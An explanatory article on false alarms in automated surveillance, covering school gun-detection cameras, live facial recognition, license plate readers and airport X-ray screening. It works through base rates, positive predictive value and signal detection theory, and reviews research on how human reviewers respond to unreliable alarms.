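# Automated threat detection in surveillance: false alarms and the people who check them

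## What is an automated threat alarm, and who checks it?

An automated threat alarm is a notice from a machine that something it has detected may be dangerous or may match a list of people or vehicles the police want to find. Schools use software to search security camera video for guns. Police forces compare passing faces and license plates with lists, and some school districts scan what students look up on school-owned devices. People in the trade use "alert" and "alarm" interchangeably.

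In most of these systems a person, the reviewer, looks at the alarm and decides whether to pass it on, act on it or dismiss it. This division of labor seems sensible because software can process video from thousands of cameras at once, which no reviewer can do, and a reviewer can usually tell an umbrella from a rifle. But it gives the reviewer a great deal of responsibility. When the software is wrong, the reviewer may be the only person who can prevent an armed police officer from confronting someone harmless.

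### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a high school runs gun-detection software on the camera above its side entrance. A student from the stage crew walks up to the door holding a cordless drill by its grip. The camera is the sensor, and the software searches each frame from it for shapes that resemble the guns in its training pictures. It gives the drill a score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures resemblance and doesn't mean there is an 86% chance that the student has a gun. The school has set its threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm, at 0.80, so an alarm goes out. With a threshold of 0.90, the same picture would have produced no alarm.

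A reviewer now gets a still picture with a box around the drill, the name of the camera and perhaps a few seconds of video. The light is poor, and the reviewer mistakes the drill for a pistol and approves the alarm. In the dispatch stage, somebody calls the emergency number, and a dispatcher sends officers to a report of a person with a gun. In the last stage, the encounter, two officers meet a teenager with a dark object in his hand.

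Information about uncertainty is lost at each step of this process. The software converts a score of 0.86 into a plain yes because it passes the threshold, and the reviewer's approval doesn't record any hesitation. The officers are then told that there is a gun, but not what the score was or that the image was unclear. They can look for themselves, but they do so at close range and already expecting a weapon.

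Facial recognition follows the same stages but uses different components. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a United States body for forensic-science standards, describes the process in detail. The software finds each face in the video, converts it into a mathematical representation (a template) and compares this with the faces on a watchlist, the list of people the police are looking for. A similarity score above the threshold produces an alert. An operator then compares the two faces, and officers may approach the person and check their identity by other means. If a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system should delete it at once.

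### What a correct alarm is

The student with the drill either has a gun or does not, so it is clear what would make an alarm about him correct. Gun detection and X-ray baggage screening both raise alarms about objects that look dangerous, and somebody can usually settle the matter afterwards by picking up the object or opening the bag. Some cases are still awkward. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) reports that the objects behind possible-weapon alerts in one Texas school district included a stage sword, a toy gun at a basketball game and a color guard's dummy rifle. These objects are shaped roughly like weapons but are not dangerous. If the software flagged a real pistol carried by a plain-clothes officer, the detection would be correct even though there was no threat.

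An alarm about a match with a list can be wrong because the face or plate isn't the one on the list, or because the list entry is no longer true. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers automated license plate readers over two months of 2025, reports 161 alerts that officers confirmed as accurate matches before finding that the vehicles were not stolen. A test of the camera would count all 161 as correct, but a driver stopped because of one would consider it a false alarm. Even a correct match doesn't always mean that the police want to arrest someone. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in which officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later explained that the alert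 concerned court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant.

When a system scans faces on a street, it is also not always possible to know whether an alert was correct. If the operator wrongly dismisses a true match, the person walks on and the alert is logged as a false alarm, so the recorded false alarm rate may be higher than the real one, as OSAC points out. If the operator approves the match but nobody manages to confirm who the person was, the guidance recommends counting the alert as "unconfirmed". Wanted people who pass without setting off an alarm leave no record. To estimate how many the system misses, testers have to put volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, send the volunteers through the crowd and count the alerts.

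Other alarms respond to patterns that somebody has judged suspicious. Lightspeed Systems, for instance, sells schools software that scans students' browsing for signs of a safety concern. One of its executives told Igbonoba that the software weighs the context of what a student does, because scanning for keywords would produce an overwhelming number of false positives. That may well be right, but a true positive is much harder to define. Some pattern alarms can be checked against a visible event, such as a fight or a smashed car window detected by a camera. But an alarm about a student's searches is essentially a claim about what the student intends or might do later. If a counselor talks to the student and nothing happens, nobody can tell from that outcome whether the counselor averted something or there was nothing to avert.

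Alarms about travel patterns raise the same problem. If software flagged any car seen on a border road three nights a week, the driver could be a smuggler or a nurse on night shifts. A search that finds nothing shows only that the car carried no contraband that night, which isn't enough to call the alarm false. Without an agreed way to decide whether an alarm was correct, nobody can compute a meaningful error rate, and the reviewer has nothing definite to check the alarm against. The Los Angeles plate readers compare plates with lists and do not attempt to analyze travel patterns.

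### Where the reviewer sits

Some reviewers work for the company that sells the software. ZeroEyes (2026), an American vendor of gun detection, runs a monitoring room staffed day and night by police and military veterans. Its analysts judge whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who else is nearby, using views from other cameras if there are any. The company says this takes three to five seconds at the fastest, which is a vendor's best case and a poor guide to the usual time. An approved alarm then goes to the emergency number and the school's own security staff at the same time. At VOLT AI, the company whose software the Texas district uses, reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment. People in such rooms see many alarms and presumably become practiced at judging them, but they lack local knowledge and are unlikely to know,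 for example, that the drama club is rehearsing a play with swords in it.

A school safety office checks alerts from closer to the scene. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's own safety staff validate or cancel each gun alert and notify the police only if they validate it. On one evening that month, they cancelled an alert within about two minutes. The district's supplier, Omnilert, lets customers choose between its own monitoring service, their own security team, an outside firm or some combination. The reviewer gets a full frame, a close-up of the suspected gun, a snippet of video and a map. According to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification for Emerging Security Threats*, one tap or click can then call the police, lock doors, sound alarms and send out mass notifications. This is convenient in a real shooting,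 but it leaves no pause between the judgment and the response. When many people receive the same alarm, the reviewer's decision has to reach all of them. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people got one such notification, and that a principal who acted on it had overlooked the cancellation.

Police who use live facial recognition often split the work. An operator in a van or control room gets the alert, and colleagues on the street approach the person. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lists the operator and the "engagement officer" as separate roles in its procedure. The operator sees the face from the video beside the watchlist picture, with details of the listed person and ideally the whole frame, so that colleagues can find the right passer-by. The person is walking away, so time is short. OSAC describes a trade-off between speed and better images. A system can quickly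 send the first picture that scores above the threshold, or it can wait for a better one. It can also attach a short video, which gives the operator more to compare but takes longer to review. According to the UK government's public guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, an officer decides whether the images match and then what to do.

In a patrol car, the officer who reviews an alert is usually also the one who acts on it, and may be driving. When a plate matches the hot list, the list of wanted plates, an alert appears on the car's computer. In Los Angeles the alert does not immediately give the reason for the listing, so the officer must look up whether the car is stolen or belongs to a missing person. The officer may also take no action. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Field Protocols* require a deputy, when it is safe to do so, to compare the plate with the camera's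 image and confirm that the listing is still active before making a stop. The policy of the Culver City Police Department, a smaller force in the same county, allows officers only to follow a car on an unverified alert. Following the car gives them more time to check the alert than the operator in the van has. Fixed roadside cameras send their alerts to desk staff at the sheriff's department, who tell patrol units about the car while still waiting for confirmation.

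Airport screeners are unusual because they traditionally search every X-ray image themselves, with or without an alarm, and decide within seconds. If a screener thinks a bag may hold a prohibited item, colleagues test it for explosives or search it by hand, so a mistaken suspicion delays the passenger by a few minutes. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a gun alarm at a school may have had just as little time to decide, but the mistake can bring officers with drawn weapons.

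### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose the school tests its camera before relying on it. Ten thousand people walk past, including 100 volunteers carrying real, unloaded guns, so that the testers know who has a gun. These numbers are invented.

| | Gun | No gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (hits) | 99 (false positives) | 189 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 9,801 (correct rejections) | 9,811 |
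| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 189, or about 48%.

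People often confuse these measures. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the camera flags 1% of harmless people, not that 1% of its alarms are false. In the table, more than half of the alarms are false because harmless people outnumber armed ones by 99 to 1, and the PPV is lower still where guns are rarer. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The camera classified 9,891 of 10,000 people correctly, or 98.9%, but a camera that never raised an alarm would have scored 99%. OSAC calls it incorrect to describe a live facial recognition system by a single accuracy figure, and asks for separate rates of missed and false matches.

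Lowering the school's threshold increases both rates, so the camera catches more guns but also raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces both. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, therefore distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person or machine tells threats from harmless cases, from the criterion, which is how readily the person or machine classifies a case as a threat. For a machine, the criterion is the threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), which equals z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the school's camera, this gives 1.28 − (−2.33), or about 3.6. If the school lowers the threshold until the camera catches 95 of the 100 guns, and d′ stays at 3.6, the false-positive rate rises to about 2.5% and the number of false alarms rises from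 99 to roughly 246. The camera then catches five more guns and raises about 147 more false alarms, although its ability to recognize guns hasn't changed.

That calculation assumes that the scores of armed and harmless cases spread equally widely, which appears to be wrong for people who search X-ray images. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 airport screeners inspect bags once as usual and once with instructions to call a bag suspicious more readily. Their d′ fell, although their ability had not changed. A related measure, which allows the evidence to vary more for bags with prohibited items than for harmless bags, stayed constant, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. If the school's camera behaved in the same way, with scores for harmless cases spread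 0.6 times as widely as those for armed cases, its five extra hits would come with about 320 extra false alarms instead of 147.

### Two ways for review to fail

The reviewer sees only the 189 people, out of the 10,000 in the test, who set off an alarm, so review can't catch the ten guns that the camera missed. The reviewer may also dismiss a true alarm and let a gun into the building, or approve a false one and send the police to look for a student who is only carrying a drill.

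Like the camera, a reviewer has a sensitivity and a criterion, and so cannot reduce both missed guns and false alarms just by being more careful. A reviewer who confirms doubtful alarms will miss few guns but send the police to many harmless people, while waiting for certainty has the opposite effect. Better pictures, more time or more skill can reduce both errors.

ZeroEyes tunes its software to prioritize catching guns over limiting false positives, because it expects its analysts to filter those out. This design is reasonable, but it relies on reviewers, rather than the alert threshold, to screen out many of the false alarms. ZeroEyes also claims that human verification eliminates all false positives. As long as some harmless objects look more like guns than some real guns do, a reviewer could guarantee this only by rejecting every alert. In Texas, VOLT AI's reviewers decide whether to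 send a flagged clip to the school, yet the district still received alerts about the toy gun, the prop sword and the color guard rifle.

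## Why can an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms?

In the school's test, just over half of the alarms were false, even though one person in a hundred was carrying a gun. Outside a test, guns and wanted people are much rarer, so the share of correct alarms can drop to a few percent even if the software stays the same.

### From error rates to the share of correct alarms

Suppose the police scan a million passers-by, and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The system has a hit rate of 90%, so it raises 45 true alarms. Its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, so the other 999,950 people set off about 1,000 false alarms. Only 45 of about 1,045 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 4%.

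Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate. Among N people there are N × b real threats, which produce N × b × h true alarms. The remaining N × (1 − b) people are harmless and produce N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

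For the million faces, the PPV is 0.000045 / (0.000045 + 0.00099995), or about 0.043. Because N cancels, scanning more people doesn't change the PPV as long as the proportion of wanted people stays the same.

Under the same rule, the odds that a flagged person is wanted equal the odds before the alarm, b/(1 − b), multiplied by h/f. Here h/f is 900, which makes an alarm strong evidence. But the odds start at 1 to 19,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 22, and the flagged person is still probably not wanted.

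A lower false-positive rate makes a large difference if the hit rate stays at 90%:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | about 1,000 | about 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45 | about 100 | about 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45 | about 10 | about 82% |

A better hit rate barely improves PPV. If the system in the top row caught all 50 wanted people, its PPV would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. As a rule of thumb, most alarms are false whenever the false-positive rate is higher than the hit rate times the base rate. For this system, that product is about 1 in 22,000.

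PPV depends on where a detector is used as well as on the detector itself. If the same 50 people walked past in a crowd of 10,000 instead of a million, the system in the top row would raise 45 true alarms and about ten false ones. A PPV measured in one place therefore may not hold in another.

Air travel shows the effect on a larger scale. Software in the European Union compares airline booking records with police databases and with patterns thought to indicate serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that such a system would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year if it were 99.9% accurate. Nobody outside the authorities can check the real figure, because member states don't have to report their false positives.

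### Why continuous video makes this harder

A school camera that runs all day gives detection software many more chances to make an error than a person walking past a police van once. Omnilert (2023) announced that Baltimore County's schools would connect its gun-detection software to 7,000 cameras. If the software checked one frame a second from each camera around the clock, it would make about 605 million judgments a day. Even a hypothetical error rate of one in 100 million would produce about six false alarms a day, or some 2,200 a year. If a real gun appeared twice a year and the software detected it both times, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

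This calculation gives the right number of mistaken frames but is a poor guide to the number of separate incidents, because consecutive frames are not independent. If a student holds a drill in view for ten seconds, the software classifies ten nearly identical frames and will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. Six mistaken frames could show six different objects or one umbrella seen for six seconds, and a system that merges repeated alarms would report the umbrella once.

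The similarity between frames also makes it less effective to require several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per frame would fall to 1 in a billion for three consecutive frames. But if the software misidentifies a drill in one frame, it will usually make the same mistake in the next two. A school needs to know how many separate false alarms the software raises each day in its own buildings, which it can't work out from the error rate per frame alone.

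### Axelsson's argument about break-ins

People working in computer security encountered this problem early, because even a small network generates an enormous number of harmless events. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the threat is.

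He imagined a site with a few dozen machines that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even if the software catches both attacks, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it catches a more realistic 70% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, about 58% of its alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

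Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognize attacks does. In published tests, he found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than this requirement allows, although the best came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective, so 1 in 100,000 isn't a universal standard. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it applies unless attacks make up a large share of all events.

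He also worked out that when no alarm sounds, there is almost certainly no attack, whatever the hit rate, because attacks are so rare. Being right about these cases doesn't show that the detector works, just as the school camera could have scored 99% without ever raising an alarm.

More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise with a recorded volume of network traffic, a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day. That is about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which he considers typical of research systems or even optimistic, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

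Erbacher intends his estimate only as an order of magnitude, and even that may be too high. Packets from one download resemble each other much as video frames do, so an analyst could perhaps dismiss thousands together. Erbacher replies that people often assume analysts can skip trivial alarms quickly, but that nobody has tested this. He also cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. Ten thousand a month is about 14 an hour, so these companies are evidently not using detectors that flag hundreds of thousands of harmless packets. The calculation explains why such detectors are impractical better than it describes a normal security office.

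His objection that researchers often test detectors on data with far too many attacks also applies to cameras. In one data set he mentions, attacks make up 40% of the cases. If 40% of passers-by were wanted, the face system with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a PPV of 99.8%. On the street in the example, its PPV is 4%.

### Alarms that add up many small coincidences

A face alert depends on one comparison, but some systems add up many weak signs, such as places visited, payments and phone contacts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person. A harmless person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anybody who matches at least 15.

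That threshold is less strict than it looks, because the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000 attributes. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes, chosen in advance, is about 3 in 10^35, but there are roughly 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15. The average harmless person matches λ = 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes. The number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, so the probability of 15 or more is about 0.000226. In a city of a million harmless people, this produces about 226 false alarms. If the city also had 50 real targets and the system flagged 45 of them, the PPV would be about 17%.

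Pollanen's main result is about how many people such a system can screen before it will probably flag somebody innocent. This critical population grows roughly in proportion to √λ × e^(λD), where D = c ln c − c + 1 and c is the threshold divided by λ. In the example, c is 3, and one false alarm is expected for about every 4,400 people. Because the growth is exponential, a small change in the threshold or the amount of data can change the critical population enormously.

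Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. This is a very demanding standard, since a city might accept one false alarm alongside 45 true ones. He also derives a limit based on PPV, which requires false alarms to remain few compared with true ones.

Collecting more data can add false alarms. If the number of monitored attributes doubles to 2,000 and the threshold stays at 15, the average harmless person matches ten, and the false alarms in the city rise from 226 to about 83,000. Pollanen concludes that such systems have a limited lifetime and that, beyond a critical scale, changing the threshold can't prevent failure. His formula doesn't support the claim about thresholds. Doubling the threshold to 30 along with the data would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.25. Pollanen doesn't say how many attributes real targets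 match, so we can't tell whether the system would still catch them.

Pollanen's main calculation also assumes that matches are independent, but someone who works beside one flagged street corner probably walks past several others. These correlations leave the average number of matches unchanged but make very high counts more common, so they generally increase false alarms. By his approximation, 365 daily observations of a person whose habits persist for about a month contain only as much information as six independent ones.

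He also assumes independence between people, and says that a shared event such as a large gathering would only make matters worse. The claim about shared events seems mistaken. If each person's false-positive rate stays the same, so does the expected number of false alarms, which is that rate times the population. Shared causes bunch the alarms together, which makes days without any alarm more likely.

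People who leave more data behind are also more likely to be falsely flagged. In another invented example, Pollanen compares two neighborhoods of 100,000 people each, one of them watched more heavily, so that chance matches there are four times as common. With 100 attributes and a threshold of three matches, the less watched neighborhood gets about 1,400 false alarms and the other about 32,300.

Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system, because such data are usually secret or proprietary. As an illustration, he applied 15 indicators, including a graduate degree and long working hours, to public census records of 30,162 people. At middle thresholds, false alarms were up to about 1.6 times as common as the Poisson model predicted, which is reasonably close. But the census can't show whether any agency flags people by an "any 15 of 1,000" rule, or how often harmless people would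 match its criteria. The model shows how wrong intuition can be about such a rule, but the figure of 226 isn't an estimate for any real city.

### How two error rates can describe one system

In the million-face example, the police could truthfully report one error per thousand faces, and a critic could truthfully report that 96% of the alarms were wrong. Both are counting the same 1,000 mistakes, but the police divide them by the number of faces scanned and the critic divides them by the number of alarms.

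In 2019, two researchers and London's Metropolitan Police disagreed about the error rate of the force's live facial recognition. The researchers, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, had observed six trials. ABC News reported that they judged only eight of 42 matches correct with "absolute confidence", which gives an error rate of 81% if the other 34 all count as wrong. The force put the rate at 0.1% because, as a privacy advocate explained to Verdict, it had divided the number of incorrect matches by the number of people whose faces the cameras scanned.

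The rate per face is useful to innocent passers-by, because it shows how likely the system is to flag them. An officer needs the rate per alarm to judge how far to trust an alert. Confusing the two is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the small chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a matching person is innocent.

Published papers add to the confusion by defining "false alarm rate" in different ways. Among the papers Erbacher reviewed, some define it as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, others as the share of alarms that are false, and several as the share of attacks missed. For the face system, these definitions give 0.1%, 96% and 10%. Axelsson recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real threats the system is expected to detect. By that measure, the face system raises about 22 false alarms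 for each wanted person it finds, which is probably the easiest figure to understand.

The Metropolitan Police now report a much lower false alarm rate per face. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives it as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about 1 in 300,000. At that rate, with the hit rate unchanged, the million-face example would have about three false alarms and 45 true ones. So a good enough detector can overcome a low base rate. But the false alarm rate alone doesn't determine the PPV, which also depends on how many wanted people walked past and how many of them the system recognized.

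### What raising the threshold buys and loses

In the table of PPVs, the hit rate stays at 90% while the false-positive rate falls, which only a better detector or better pictures can achieve. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it removes some true ones too. If the scores for wanted and harmless people are equally spread out, the face system has a d′ of about 4.4, which can be used to calculate this loss. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000 reduces the true alarms from 45 to about 37 and gives a PPV of 27%. At 1 in 100,000, the system finds only about 27 of the 50 wanted people, with a PPV of 73%.

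The police would avoid about 990 false alarms but miss 18 more wanted people. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on who the 18 are. The police can arrest a shoplifter another day, but they may not get a second chance to stop someone on the way to an attack. An extremely high threshold would make almost every alarm correct, but Pollanen points out that it would also produce hardly any alarms.

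Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in 2024 that no law or formal policy in Britain required a particular threshold for live facial recognition. A Metropolitan Police director suggested that forces could lower the threshold in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. That may be reasonable, since in an emergency a dangerous person is more likely to be nearby and a miss would do more harm. But a lower threshold would also produce more false alarms when officers have the least time to check them.

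### When a low PPV is acceptable

A system can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Acting on an alarm makes sense when the PPV times the benefit of catching a real threat is greater than (1 − PPV) times the harm of a mistaken check. At a PPV of 4.3%, the benefit of catching one threat has to be more than about 22 times the harm of one mistaken check. Baggage screening easily meets this condition, because a false alarm usually delays a passenger by a few minutes, while a missed bomb could kill everyone on the plane. Even a PPV far below 4% might be defensible there.

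The same reasoning supports a camera that sends many doubtful pictures to a reviewer who can dismiss each within seconds. This review also raises the PPV of the alarms that reach the police. The reasoning is much weaker if the check is itself dangerous. Glancing at a screen 22 times for each real threat is a small burden compared with 22 visits by armed officers to harmless teenagers. Anyone who defends a low PPV therefore has to explain what happens to a person between the false alarm and its correction.

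Many people seem willing to accept a large number of false alarms. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, where trust in the police is high. Each respondent read about software that flags some of 200 passengers and officers who then check the flagged passengers' personal information to find the false alarms. The respondents then chose whether to prioritize identifying criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 sea passengers.

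No scenario included more than 30 false alarms, so the estimates are near the top of the range respondents were asked about. The researchers also assumed that the officers' check always clears an innocent passenger, which they acknowledge is the best case. The number of real criminals in the scenarios, which ranged from none to four, had no detectable effect on the answers. Respondents may therefore have been expressing a general preference for security instead of weighing false alarms against criminals caught. They also probably did not have the full scale in mind. If 0.1% of European passengers is 500,000 people a year, 26 in every 200 would be about 65 million.

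## Do reviewers start to ignore real threats when most alarms are false?

The argument for accepting a low PPV depends on reviewers examining the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, which is doubtful. After many false alarms, people may respond slowly or not at all to new ones, even true ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Experiments have produced it, including a strong version in one with airport screeners. But it doesn't appear everywhere, and some of what looks like neglect is a sensible response to a machine that is usually wrong.

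### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warnings, distinguished two ways people can depend on a detector. Compliance means acting when it raises an alarm, and reliance means trusting that all is well when it doesn't. A school guard who hurries to the side entrance at every gun alarm is complying with the camera, while one who does paperwork between alarms, confident that the camera would detect a gun, is relying on it.

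On Meyer's account, compliance should follow the PPV, the chance that an alarm is correct. Reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases without an alarm that are harmless. In the school's test, the camera had a PPV of 48% and an NPV of 9,801/9,811, or 99.9%. If the school lowers the threshold to catch 95 guns instead of 90, the PPV falls to about 28%, but the camera misses five guns instead of ten. The guard then has good reason to take each alarm less seriously, but no reason to rely less on the camera when it is silent.

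In practice, people don't fully separate compliance from reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that announced every failure. A third group's aid also announced all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, for a PPV of 56%. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

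The students who heard false alarms still confirmed 93% of the true alarms, but they responded more slowly, apparently because they read the gauge before answering. They took an average of 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03. Students whose aid missed most failures responded to its few alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

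False alarms seemed to damage reliance too. The aid with the false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have safely ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet they controlled the target worse than students with the perfect aid did, even in trials without any alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole aid as unreliable. They also consider whether the students looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. This explanation may be better than they allow, because an alarm sounded in 72 of that group's 80 trials, so it made sense to prepare for one. The experiment had only eight students in each group, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

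Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, removed this difficulty by showing a red or green cue before every picture. Their 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. In two of the four groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time, while red cues were correct 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The group with the more accurate red cues relied on the green cues, but the other group showed no reliance on them, even though they were equally accurate for both. In the remaining two groups, less accurate green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with red cues.

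So false alarms can make people distrust a detector when it raises no alarm, even if it rarely misses a threat. How much this matters depends on whether they can check for threats another way. Someone in a monitoring room can't watch thousands of cameras without the software, however little they trust it. A school guard who distrusts the detector can look out of the window, and may notice a gun that it missed.

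### What airport screeners did with unreliable alarms

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images. Unlike students in a laboratory, screeners have experience of the task and are responsible for people's safety. Software marked areas that might contain explosives, and the researchers varied its accuracy, its d′ (how well it distinguished explosives from harmless items) and its positive predictive value (PPV, the share of its alarms that were correct).

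When the screeners could find the targets well on their own, they were confident and the software added little. On harder targets they were less confident, and software that was good at telling targets from harmless bags (a high d′) helped them considerably. But the smaller the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV), the less often they complied with an alarm. When the software wrongly flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets, where they most needed help.

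Alarms were correct more often in this experiment than they are at airports. A false-alarm rate of 20% and a PPV of 0.3 imply that roughly 8% of the bags or more contained explosives. Real bombs are so rare that nearly every explosives alarm at a checkpoint is false. Covert tests and images of prohibited items projected into scans of real bags raise the share of bags with a target to about 2% to 4%. If 2% of bags appeared to contain explosives and the software caught 80% of them while flagging 10% of the rest, its PPV would be about 14%. The experiment didn't test PPVs that low, but if compliance keeps falling as the PPV falls, working screeners may dismiss more true alarms than those in the experiment did.

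A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems on human–machine system performance* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), found much less neglect and a different problem. The researchers tested 112 screeners from one airport and analyzed the results of 99. Each screener inspected 534 bags, with 15 seconds per bag. Of these bags, 64 contained bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The software checked only for explosives. It correctly marked 48 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, for a PPV of 60%.

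The three groups got different kinds of wrong alarms. For one group, they were all on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, meaning that the software marked something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. The third group got half of each.

Screeners in each group detected 90% to 93% of the bombs, compared with 75% for the software alone. All three groups complied with correct alarms equally often and recognized many of the false ones, so at this PPV they were both using the alarms and checking them. The experiment doesn't contradict the earlier finding that compliance falls as alarms become less reliable, because the PPV was the same for every group.

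Screeners who received miscues, alarms that marked a harmless object when the weapon was elsewhere in the bag, missed more knives, with a difference of about eight percentage points between groups. A screener may correctly decide that the marked object isn't a bomb but stop searching before finding the knife, so even an alarm that is judged correctly can contribute to a miss. In the group that received only miscues, every wrong alarm meant there was a weapon somewhere else in the bag, and some screeners may have worked this out. The mixed group had no such clue, and it also missed more guns than screeners whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags.

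Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag the software marks to a second search, while screeners continue to inspect the images for guns, knives and any bombs the software missed. The first screener then no longer decides whether to dismiss an explosives alarm. This works at an airport because a second search takes little effort, but a school can't sensibly send armed police to every alarm just so its reviewer doesn't have to judge which ones are real.

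### People miss rare things even without false alarms

Reviewers may miss some threats because threats are rare, whether or not the machine raises false alarms. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in 2005, people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, and here it occurred without any false alarms. With realistic X-ray images of bags, Wolfe's group later found that people missed 20% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 46% at 2%.

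*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects (d′) showed no consistent change. The average criterion shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The true figure is probably smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

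Haste explains some of the misses. People who keep answering "no target" start to do so quickly and automatically. In one experiment, people no longer missed rare targets more often when they could correct their last answer, so they had evidently noticed some of the targets just after pressing the wrong key. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that allowing corrections made only a marginal difference in difficult searches.

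Training does not seem to solve the problem either. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested recently trained American officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* and found that they missed rare targets too. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

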